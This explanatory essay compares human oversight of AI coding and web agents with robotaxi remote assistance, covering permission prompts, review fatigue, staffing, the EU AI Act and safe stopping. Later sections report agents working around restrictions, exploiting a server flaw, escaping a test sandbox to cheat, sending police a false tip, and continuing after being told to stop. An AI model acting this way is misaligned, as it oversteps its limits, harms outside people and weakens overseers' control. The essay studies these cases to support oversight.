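An agent that can't settle a question may stop and ask, as a robotaxi does at a closed street. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, stops most often to let the user choose between approaches it has proposed (35% of stops), according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Other reasons include vague instructions (13%) and missing passwords or access rights (12%). The person who answers does a remote assistant's job, because the agent then continues the work itself.

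Someone who takes over the keyboard or browser and does a step by hand is the counterpart of the remote driver. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes agents that let the user do this at any time, and places OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, in this group. In Claude Code's auto mode, the current default on most plans, an automatic check blocks certain actions outright, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside address. A user who still wants the action has to leave auto mode or run the command in person (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Latency hardly matters in such a takeover, because a file or web page usually stays as it is until the user acts, but finding out what the agent has already done is harder.

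The technical supervisor's release corresponds to the *permission prompt*, a message asking the user to allow an action before the agent carries it out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI let the user approve an action once or grant a broader permission for the session or longer. Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, asks for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The German supervisor, by contrast, has to assess each manoeuvre.

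| Fleet role | Counterpart at an agent operator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | Answers an agent's question, and the agent continues | Choosing between two approaches that Claude Code proposes |
| Remote driver | Does a step by hand | Running a command that auto mode has blocked |
| Technical supervisor | Releases certain actions and can switch the agent off | Approving a command in Codex or a plan in Devin |

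The match is loosest for the technical supervisor. A German keeper has to appoint a qualified person, but the person who approves an agent's command is usually whoever is using it, as if a robotaxi's passenger had to supervise the car. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the strain on users, who have to give permission, check the agent's accuracy and foresee the consequences of its steps while trying to get something done.

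Agents also respond differently to a refusal. If a German supervisor withholds a release, the shuttle does not move. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents are designed to look for another path when a user denies a permission. This helps if the agent can finish the task without a sensitive file the user withheld, but it causes trouble if the user objected to the aim and not just to the command.

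A robotaxi usually requests help because it is uncertain, whereas an AI agent's permission prompt usually appears because the action is of a certain type, even if it is routine. The people overseeing agents therefore see many requests that need no thought, which affects how carefully they read the rest.

### Five levels based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues classify agents by what the user still has to do. Their "operator" is the person using the agent, not the organisation that deploys it.

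| Level | User's role | What the user can do | Nearest fleet role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on demand | Driver with driver assistance |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can take over at any time | Remote driver, during a takeover |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback; may be unable to take over | Remote assistant |
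| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles, supplies passwords, signs off consequential actions | Technical supervisor |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log; can use an emergency off-switch | None |

Feng's levels do not match those in SAE International's J3016. SAE's Level 5 is about where a car can drive, whereas Feng's Level 5 means the user can only switch the agent off, even if the agent works in a very small area. A robotaxi with remote assistance is Level 4 under J3016, and its staff are somewhere between consultants and approvers on Feng's scale.

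Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. In their example, the same agent, with the same tools, is asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At Level 3 it asks the user which literature to explore further. At Level 4 it chooses for itself and pauses only for a login or to confirm the report's format. The distinction is useful because an agent operator can reduce a capable agent's autonomy without replacing the agent.

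They also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A tester would first run the agent without help, then add human involvement until it passed a set of tasks. But this measures how much help the agent needs, which is close to measuring its capability. A capable agent designed to consult the user would still pass unaided and count as Level 5. A certifier would do better to check whether the agent consults people when its design requires it to.

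The scale has no equivalent of the requirement that a Level 4 car reach a safe stop when nobody answers. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) still uses the scale's five levels and cites J3016 as proof that such scales can serve as a basis for regulation.

### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, from Claude Code and from other companies' agents that use Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, the study measures *turns*, which last from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January.

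New users, who have had about ten sessions, interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent work without approvals more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with roughly 20% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

That is plausible, but an interruption is not necessarily a safety check. Users most often interrupt to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The study's data also don't show how often users should have interrupted but didn't.

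Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and the difference grows as tasks get harder. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic considers this a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but acknowledges that the model may ask at the wrong moments.

Across the other companies' agents, 73% of *tool calls*, an agent's individual actions, appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. An AI model made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see checks its customers carry out elsewhere. The Claude Code figures predate August 2026, when auto mode became the default and the automatic check took over most approvals.

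### How carefully people read approval prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Plans may simply contain more to disagree with, but they also describe the agent's intentions in words that a person can judge.

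Anthropic tested the prompts on 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier, an AI model that screens each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

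The testers and the classifier together would have done little better than the classifier alone. Of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, the testers refused only six, or about 5%, which is worse than their overall rate. A rule requiring both to approve each command would have blocked 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%. Adding a tired human reviewer therefore gives much less protection than a second opinion might be expected to give.

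Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since it sells an agent that is worth more when it runs without interruption. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%.

Other researchers found people more alert, though far from reliable. In the preregistered experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who approved actions as they came up allowed 40% of those that went beyond the task. In an early sample of 94 people, rules that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than live approval did. The tasks differed from Anthropic's, so the two studies do not establish a general rate at which people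 catch bad actions.

The prompts are part of the problem. Most show one line of raw code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, and by default ChatGPT Actions and Manus, a general-purpose agent, ask for permission without giving context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users had switched approvals off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a command to run a script called "setup" looks routine whatever the script contains.

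Companies have responded mainly by asking people less often, as Waymo did after the San Francisco power cut. One method is to run an agent's commands in a *sandbox*, a closed-off area where they can't affect anything outside. Anthropic reported that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The other is an AI reviewer such as auto mode, which returns to human approval after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that users often have to choose between constant prompts and an AI reviewer they have little control over. Anthropic's experiment weakens the case for the prompts, but the objection about control still holds.

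### Reviewing finished work

Some agent operators check the result instead of each step. In programming, they review a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that a colleague traditionally approves before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

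The company reached its target after ten months. By then, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, and there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, and approvals without comment stayed at about half.

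For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number that received a human review with comments rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Each reviewer therefore did about as much careful work as before, and most of the extra pull requests were either approved without comment or not reviewed by a human.

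The share of the company's pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many follow-up fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures can't detect hidden defects or code that becomes harder to maintain.

More human review might not have caught such defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing agents. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot, so reviewers like these can't rely on how sure they feel to decide when to look harder.

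There is little evidence from ordinary workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either controlled studies with artificial checking tasks or conceptual argument. The study by He and colleagues is therefore valuable, even though it covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI.

### One person, several agents

Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organisation who regularly run several coding agents at once for *ParallelPilot*. Most ran two to four agents, most commonly three. The most that each person had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one person who used a cloud service to hand small, isolated tasks to 20 agents. Participants missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which window belonged to which task. One participant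 who ran five or six agents was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine".

The researchers then built a dashboard that shows each agent's state and flags those waiting for a person. Sixteen developers did matched tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest moment. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents.

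The dashboard removes much of the work of finding the agent that needs attention, which Olsen and Goodrich listed as one part of interaction time, but it doesn't make the agent's problem quicker to understand. By their formula, a person who spends five minutes on an agent after every 15 minutes of its work can handle (15 + 5) ÷ 5 = 4 agents, which is close to the number the developers managed. A Waymo assistant covers more than 40 cars largely because each answer takes seconds.

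### Staffing 500 agents

Suppose an agent operator runs 500 agents and each sends a request every 30 minutes, counting the time it waits. The rate is an assumption, the same as for the invented fleet of 1,000 cars. The queueing model used for the fleet gives these figures:

| | Answer takes 30 seconds | Answer takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| People busy on average | 8.3 | 83.3 |
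| Fewest people who can keep up | 9 | 84 |
| People needed for a mean wait under 4 seconds | 11 | 95 |
| People needed if each is busy at most 70% of the time | 12 | 120 |
| Agents per person at that staffing | 42 | 4 |

A waiting agent usually doesn't block a street, so its operator can accept longer queues. But longer queues barely reduce staffing when answers take five minutes. With 88 people on duty, the average wait would be about half a minute, and the operator would need at least 84 however long the agents could wait. To cover the 70% row around the clock, the operator would need to employ about 500 people, as many as it has agents, or about 50 if answers took 30 seconds.

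Five minutes is a realistic time for some requests. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute. The median AI-written pull request at the company that He and colleagues studied changed 66 lines, so reading it once would take about 1.7 to 3.3 minutes. The reviewer also has to learn what the change is for and decide whether it is right.

If an operator hired 12 people expecting answers to take 30 seconds, but careful answers took five minutes, the staff could answer only 2.4 requests a minute. Only about 70 of the 500 agents would be working at any moment while the rest waited. To keep all the agents working, the staff would have to answer each request in 43 seconds or less. They would probably end up hurrying, because managers can see idle agents on a screen but can't see hasty answers.

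In practice, some requests will take longer than others. If nine in ten take 30 seconds and one in ten takes five minutes, the operator needs 23 people at 70% workload, and the long requests make up just over half the work. If a sandbox then removes 84% of requests, all of them short, the work falls by only 44% and the operator still needs 13 people. Staff time can therefore fall by a much smaller percentage than the number of requests.

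The calculation also assumes that anyone can answer any request, which is less likely for agents than for cars. A closed street looks much the same to any trained assistant, but a question about a company's payment software may need someone who knows that software. If each person oversaw four fixed agents and answers took five minutes, the operator would need 125 people, and agents would wait about three minutes on average. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight of many agents as a problem of allocating attention, with rules for when an agent must pause. Such rules reduce the load only if the agents apply them correctly.

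### What the EU AI Act asks of oversight staff

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, which include certain uses in areas such as hiring and credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Article 14 applies to the system's design. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

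- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure so that it halts "in a safe state".

The last of these resembles the German supervisor's power to deactivate a vehicle, although an agent may not actually halt when told to. For some remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A similar second opinion might have helped at the school bus on East Oltorf Street.

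Article 26 applies to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, which for an agent would normally be the agent operator. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, report serious incidents, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must also tell affected workers before using such a system at work.

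These duties do not apply yet. They were due to cover most high-risk uses from August 2026, but the technical standards were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

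Many agents will never fall under these articles. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents are not a separate category, and the high-risk duties apply only to agents classified as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one that edits a company's website probably wouldn't be, even if it could delete the customer database. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

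The Act is broader and vaguer than the German rules for driverless vehicles. It expects staff to be able to monitor the system, whereas the German technical supervisor only has to respond to signals. But Articles 14 and 26 do not specify a qualification, which actions need a person's approval, or how many systems one person may oversee. They also place the duties on companies, not on the individual overseer. An operator with 12 people who answer in 43 seconds could formally comply, unless an authority decided that such people lack the "necessary support". Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy. Anthropic's testers became less careful as they received more prompts, and a reminder would probably not have changed that for long.

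### Fleet practices worth copying

**Task-by-task certification.** An agent operator could certify people separately for each type of request, as Waymo does, at least for a few consequential actions such as payments, changes to live databases or messages to customers. *Looks Fine to Me* gives the best argument for this, because people who can't tell when their own checking is inadequate need someone else to test them. The operator could also slip a harmless imitation of a dangerous command into ordinary work, as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment, and record who refuses it.

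There are good reasons to require certification for only a few tasks and to limit how many prompts each person handles. Agents' work is much more varied than robotaxis' requests for help, splitting staff by qualification lengthens queues, and training would not eliminate fatigue. Regular tests with planted commands would still be worthwhile.

**Logged answers.** Fleet companies record who advised which car, and similar records are easy to keep for agents because the whole exchange takes place in software. He and colleagues used review records to show that a shrinking share of pull requests received a written comment, which the company's count of completed pull requests did not show. A useful log includes what the person could see and how long they took, since readers can learn little from a list of answers that are nearly all "yes".

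Such detailed records can expose passwords and customer data, and managers can use them to monitor employees minute by minute or to blame whoever clicked last. An operator can reduce these risks by removing secrets, restricting access and using the timings to set staffing levels instead of individual targets. The objection is stronger for minor actions, where a simple record of the decision is enough.

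The German rules specify who may release a manoeuvre, and Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require something similar for high-risk AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. The chart doesn't help if the person named on it can't stop the agent or has never seen its logs.

A named person can also become a scapegoat for a system that nobody could have supervised properly. German law reduces this risk by making the vehicle's keeper liable even when not at fault and by requiring insurance that covers the supervisor. A company that operates AI agents should likewise accept liability, and it should give the named person the right to reduce the number of running agents when requests exceed what the staff can handle.

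Driverless fleets are a poor model for publishing how often systems request human help, since none of the seven companies gave Senator Markey the rates he asked for. Anthropic has published more about how often people interrupt and overrule its coding agent, Claude Code, than Waymo has about its cars. This includes a version of the figure the senator wanted most, the share of cases in which human input changes the plan. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans and 3% of its individual actions.

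Robotaxi companies object that raw request counts mislead, and the objection applies at least as strongly to AI agents, because an operator under pressure to report a low rate could make its agents ask less. Claude Code asks more on harder tasks, as a careful agent should. Operators should therefore publish the rate for each type of task, along with the share of answers that changed what the agent did and the share of planted errors that staff caught. An agent that asked less often would then look better only if its overseers were still catching mistakes.

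## Stopping an AI agent safely

A Level 4 car can wait for an answer to its request because it can reach a minimal risk condition without help. Agent operators would gain a lot if their agents could do the same, because a job would merely be late if the person who answers the agent's questions were busy or asleep.

An AI agent is easier to halt than a car in one respect. It acts through tool calls, such as editing a file or sending a message, and software can stop it almost at once by refusing to pass those calls on. But halting an agent does not reverse what it has already done, and some tasks are worse left half done than never started.

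### A draft, a migration and a set of payments

An agent drafting a report can stop at any point, and someone else can continue the draft later. The exception is a document that people are already using. For example, if an agent stops halfway through updating a live price list, the list will contain a mixture of old and new prices. The agent can avoid this by working on a copy, and most online editors also keep earlier versions.

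A *database migration* changes how a database stores its information. Suppose an online shop keeps a million customers' addresses in a single field, and an agent has to split them into street and city. It plans to add two empty fields, copy the addresses in batches, switch the shop's software to the new fields and then delete the old one, but it halts after copying 400,000 addresses.

In that order, the halt does little harm, because the shop still uses the old field. The main risk is that some customers whose addresses the agent has already copied will move before the work resumes, so the agent must check for changes. If it had switched the software to the new field first, 600,000 customers would appear to have no address, and the shop could not send their orders. Once the agent has deleted the old field, only a backup can restore any missing data, and restoring last night's backup would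 erase today's orders.

Databases have long had a partial remedy, the *transaction*, which groups a program's changes so that they take effect together when the program commits them. If the program fails before then, the database discards the changes. But an open transaction can stop other programs from changing the same records, so a paused agent could freeze part of the shop. Some database systems, including MySQL, also make changes to a table's structure permanent immediately, even inside a transaction.

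Payments are harder to reverse. Suppose an agent has to pay 200 suppliers €500 each and halts after 100. It has sent €50,000, which the company can recover only with the help of the banks or the suppliers. If the payments were correct, the halt only delays payment to the other 100 suppliers. The greater danger is that someone restarts from the top of the list and pays the first 100 suppliers twice. The agent may also have sent the next payment without receiving a confirmation, so its records don't show whether the money left the account.

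| Task | What a halt midway leaves | What makes it recoverable | What the operator can't simply take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a document | An unfinished file | Saved versions | Nothing, unless someone has relied on the text |
| Migrating a database | Data in two formats; possibly a broken shop | Small batches, a record of progress, a backup | Deleted data without a backup |
| Sending payments | Some suppliers paid, others not; one payment perhaps uncertain | A unique reference for each payment | Money already sent |

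### What checkpoints, undo and staged commits add

A *checkpoint* is a saved record of progress from which the work can resume. In the migration, it would show which batches the agent has finished. For the payments, the agent should record each one before sending it and again after the confirmation arrives, so that a stop leaves at most one payment in doubt. Many payment services also accept a unique reference with each instruction and ignore any repeat of it, which makes it harmless to restart from the top of the list.

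Undo restores an earlier state, but it becomes less useful as other people build on the change. Reversing a migration after a minute may be harmless, but after a day it may lose a day's orders. Some actions cannot truly be undone. A company can ask for its money back or correct a mistaken email, but these new actions only make up for the old one, and the recipient has still read the email.

In a *staged commit*, the agent prepares its changes where they have no effect, then applies them in a single step. It could enter all 200 payments as drafts, for a person to release together. Stopping the agent before the release is harmless, but after the release the bank makes the payments even if the agent is stopped. If every payment is in the wrong currency, the mistake reaches all 200 suppliers, whereas an agent paying one at a time might have reached only 100 before somebody noticed. Releasing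 ten payments first and checking them reduces that risk.

These techniques suggest a counterpart to the minimal risk condition. An agent has stopped safely if it has left no step half done, other people can keep working with what it leaves behind, and a record shows what it has changed. The operator has to define that state for each task, whereas a driverless car can use the same kinds of stop on almost any trip.

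A moving car has to act to become safe, for example by driving to the shoulder. It is better if an AI agent can stop safely without taking any further action, because a software crash or lost connection may prevent it from cleaning up. Operators can arrange the work so that every intermediate state is acceptable, as in the migration that deletes the old field last. They can also have other software clean up, for instance by setting the database to cancel any transaction that has been idle too long.

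An operator also needs both a gentle and an abrupt way to stop an agent. When a driverless vehicle in Germany is deactivated, it first finds a suitable place to stop. Similarly, a payment agent that is working properly should finish its current payment before stopping. If it is paying the wrong people, the operator should cut off its access immediately, even if that leaves the status of one payment uncertain.

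Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an abrupt stop that the company uses in its own testing. A classifier looks in real time for a model that is trying to escape a test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task does little harm in a test, but in the middle of real payments it would still leave some suppliers unpaid.

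### How often an action can't be reversed

In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, but such calls are certainly not spread evenly. An agent that edits drafts may never take an irreversible action, while one that answers customers' emails takes one with every reply. An operator therefore has to look at what its own agents do rather than rely on the average, which would imply a 55% chance of at least one irreversible call in a task with 100 calls.

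Whether an action is reversible also depends on its setting. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, and sending an email is reversible while the mail system holds it back. An operator can therefore make more actions reversible without changing the agent, by adding backups or delaying outgoing messages by a few minutes. Revealing confidential information remains irreversible, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

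### Claude worked around restrictions

Safe stopping points help only if an agent stops when it should. A Level 4 car has to recognise its operating limits and respond to them. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) presents evidence that Anthropic's Claude models do not always do so. In most of the cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

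Anthropic describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a flaw in its software, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact, but a list of identified cases doesn't show how often Claude behaved this way or how often it met a restriction and stopped.

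Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It used a form to send the police a tip about having seen someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the website contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it.

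The police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". The delay matters because a person watching the run might have withdrawn the message within minutes. Instead, by September, only a spam filter had kept an invented witness out of a murder investigation. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, much as a robotaxi company might shrink its operating area after an incident. The suspension does not cover Claude's internal use, where some of the other cases may have arisen.

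Claude did not break an explicit rule in this case. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit forms. Driverless cars, by contrast, may drive only in areas and conditions that the manufacturer has included. An agent limited to a list of permitted actions, such as reading pages and filling in forms on test copies, would have had no permission to contact the police, but it also couldn't do harmless things that nobody thought to list.

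### Noticing a limit and stopping at it

A more serious incident occurred when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the intended scope and its actions affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

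Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but with such a small sample the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The figure applies only to a model that has been told to attack something and lacks its normal safeguards. Agents with everyday tasks presumably overstep much less often.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing code, to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026).

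In a September 2026 assessment of earlier incidents, Anthropic examined whether Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation. Researchers edited the record of one session to make it clearer that the systems were real, then let the model continue. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. In some of the incidents, the models did try to stop the task.

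A language model can correctly describe a danger and then carry on, because nothing in its design forces its actions to follow from its statements. This failure differs from that of a car that misreads the road without detecting the error. Engineers build an automated driving system so that detecting a departure from its limits triggers the fallback. Training can strengthen the connection between a language model's statements and its actions, but software that blocks the action doesn't rely on that connection.

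Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for the attacks but less reassuring about working around restrictions, because an agent that is only collecting data can also run into a login page or a paywall.

### Do agents stop when told?

Some published tests come close to measuring this. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed 0.8% of the time in one evaluation of harmful action, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In another, set in Claude Code, it acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time when testers had written the beginning of its response, compared with 40% to 48% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview did better than the earlier model in each test, but its own rates differed so much between the two that a single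 figure for how safely an agent behaves would mean little without a description of the test.

Anthropic monitored the same model and found that it got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (individual outputs). A busy company can quickly produce a million completions, which could still include up to 100 such cases.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (July 2026) described a constructed scenario in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem and kept raising it after a simulated version of chief executive Dario Amodei told it to stop. It also helped an employee blow the whistle. The lead researcher said the findings expose serious gaps in control and accountability, though such artificial scenarios can't show how often this would happen in a real company.

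An agent that continues whenever it believes it is right is hard to stop when it is wrong, though many people would sympathise with Claude here because the fictional Amodei was ignoring a safety failure. German law requires a vehicle to refuse dangerous manoeuvres but always accept deactivation. Similarly, an agent could be allowed to decline a task and say why, but not to continue one after an authorised person has ended it.

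Measuring how safely an agent stops would not be difficult. Testers could send a stop order at a random moment in many ordinary tasks, then count the actions the agent takes afterwards and check the state it leaves the work in. Both results matter for a migration or a payment run, because an agent that halts instantly can still leave the work in a bad state.

### Microsoft's draft code and Nadella's emergency brake

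On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training and is asking for feedback (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

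The rule about failing a task fits most of the October cases. A model that followed it would have reported that the data required a fee and stopped. The rule might not have prevented the false police tip, because the model wasn't working around any rule against forms. Accepting shutdown doesn't guarantee a safe state, so operators would still need checkpoints and staged commits.

A code also works only as well as the training that instils it. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat advanced models like employees with powerful access, who can make mistakes or come under an attacker's influence. The controls on what a model may reach and do must therefore sit outside it, so that they don't depend on its cooperation. Nadella also wants an "emergency brake" with which an authorised person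 can pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*).

A paused agent keeps its place, so a person can look at the work and let it continue, but it may also keep a database transaction open. Shutting the agent down ends the transaction but can lose its record of what it was doing, unless there is a checkpoint.

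The brake is most useful for long tasks. If an agent is copying a million records, somebody has time to notice a mistake and intervene. But an agent can submit a web form in a second, and in the Philadelphia case nobody noticed for two months. Quick, irreversible actions have to be blocked or sent for approval before the agent takes them. Nadella's other principles help afterwards, especially prompt disclosure to those affected and tamper-proof records that people can read.

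### Would frequent stops make agents useless?

Companies use AI agents to finish work without supervision, and every stop reduces that benefit. Suppose a task takes 100 actions and a person needs ten minutes to answer each question. An agent that asked before every action would wait almost 17 hours. Too many stops can also make agents less safe, because people who tire of approval prompts stop reading them or switch them off.

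Stopping an agent at every step is too slow, but an operator can have it ask only before irreversible actions. If these make up 0.8% of all actions, the average wait for the same task falls from 17 hours to 8 minutes. The agent can often continue with other parts of the work while it waits, or save its questions for one conversation. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) recommends planning these checks in advance by considering when a new junior employee should stop and check, and what they should show to prove they are on track.

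Requiring a person to approve every irreversible action does not work for an agent whose actions are all irreversible, such as one that answers customers by email. Approving many of the replies would take a person almost as much work as writing them. The operator can instead delay messages by a few minutes, limit refunds to a small sum, and require approval only for unusual cases.

Stopping at a restriction has a bigger downside, because some of the tasks an agent abandons would have ended well. Suppose a workaround saves 20 minutes and goes wrong once in 100 attempts. The other 99 attempts save 33 hours, so the workaround saves time overall if the one failure wastes less than that. But the agent usually can't estimate how much harm a failure would do, and other people may bear it. The Philadelphia police gained nothing from Claude's practice task and had no chance to refuse it. Where a restriction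 protects someone outside the company, the agent should stop even if the workaround would save the company time on average.

The way companies measure agents can discourage them from stopping safely. If a test counts only finished tasks, an agent that stops at a paywall and reports it gets the same score as one that crashes. Test designers could include some tasks that an agent can't finish without breaking a rule, and award points for stopping with a clear explanation. They would also need ordinary tasks, so that an agent can't score well by always giving up.
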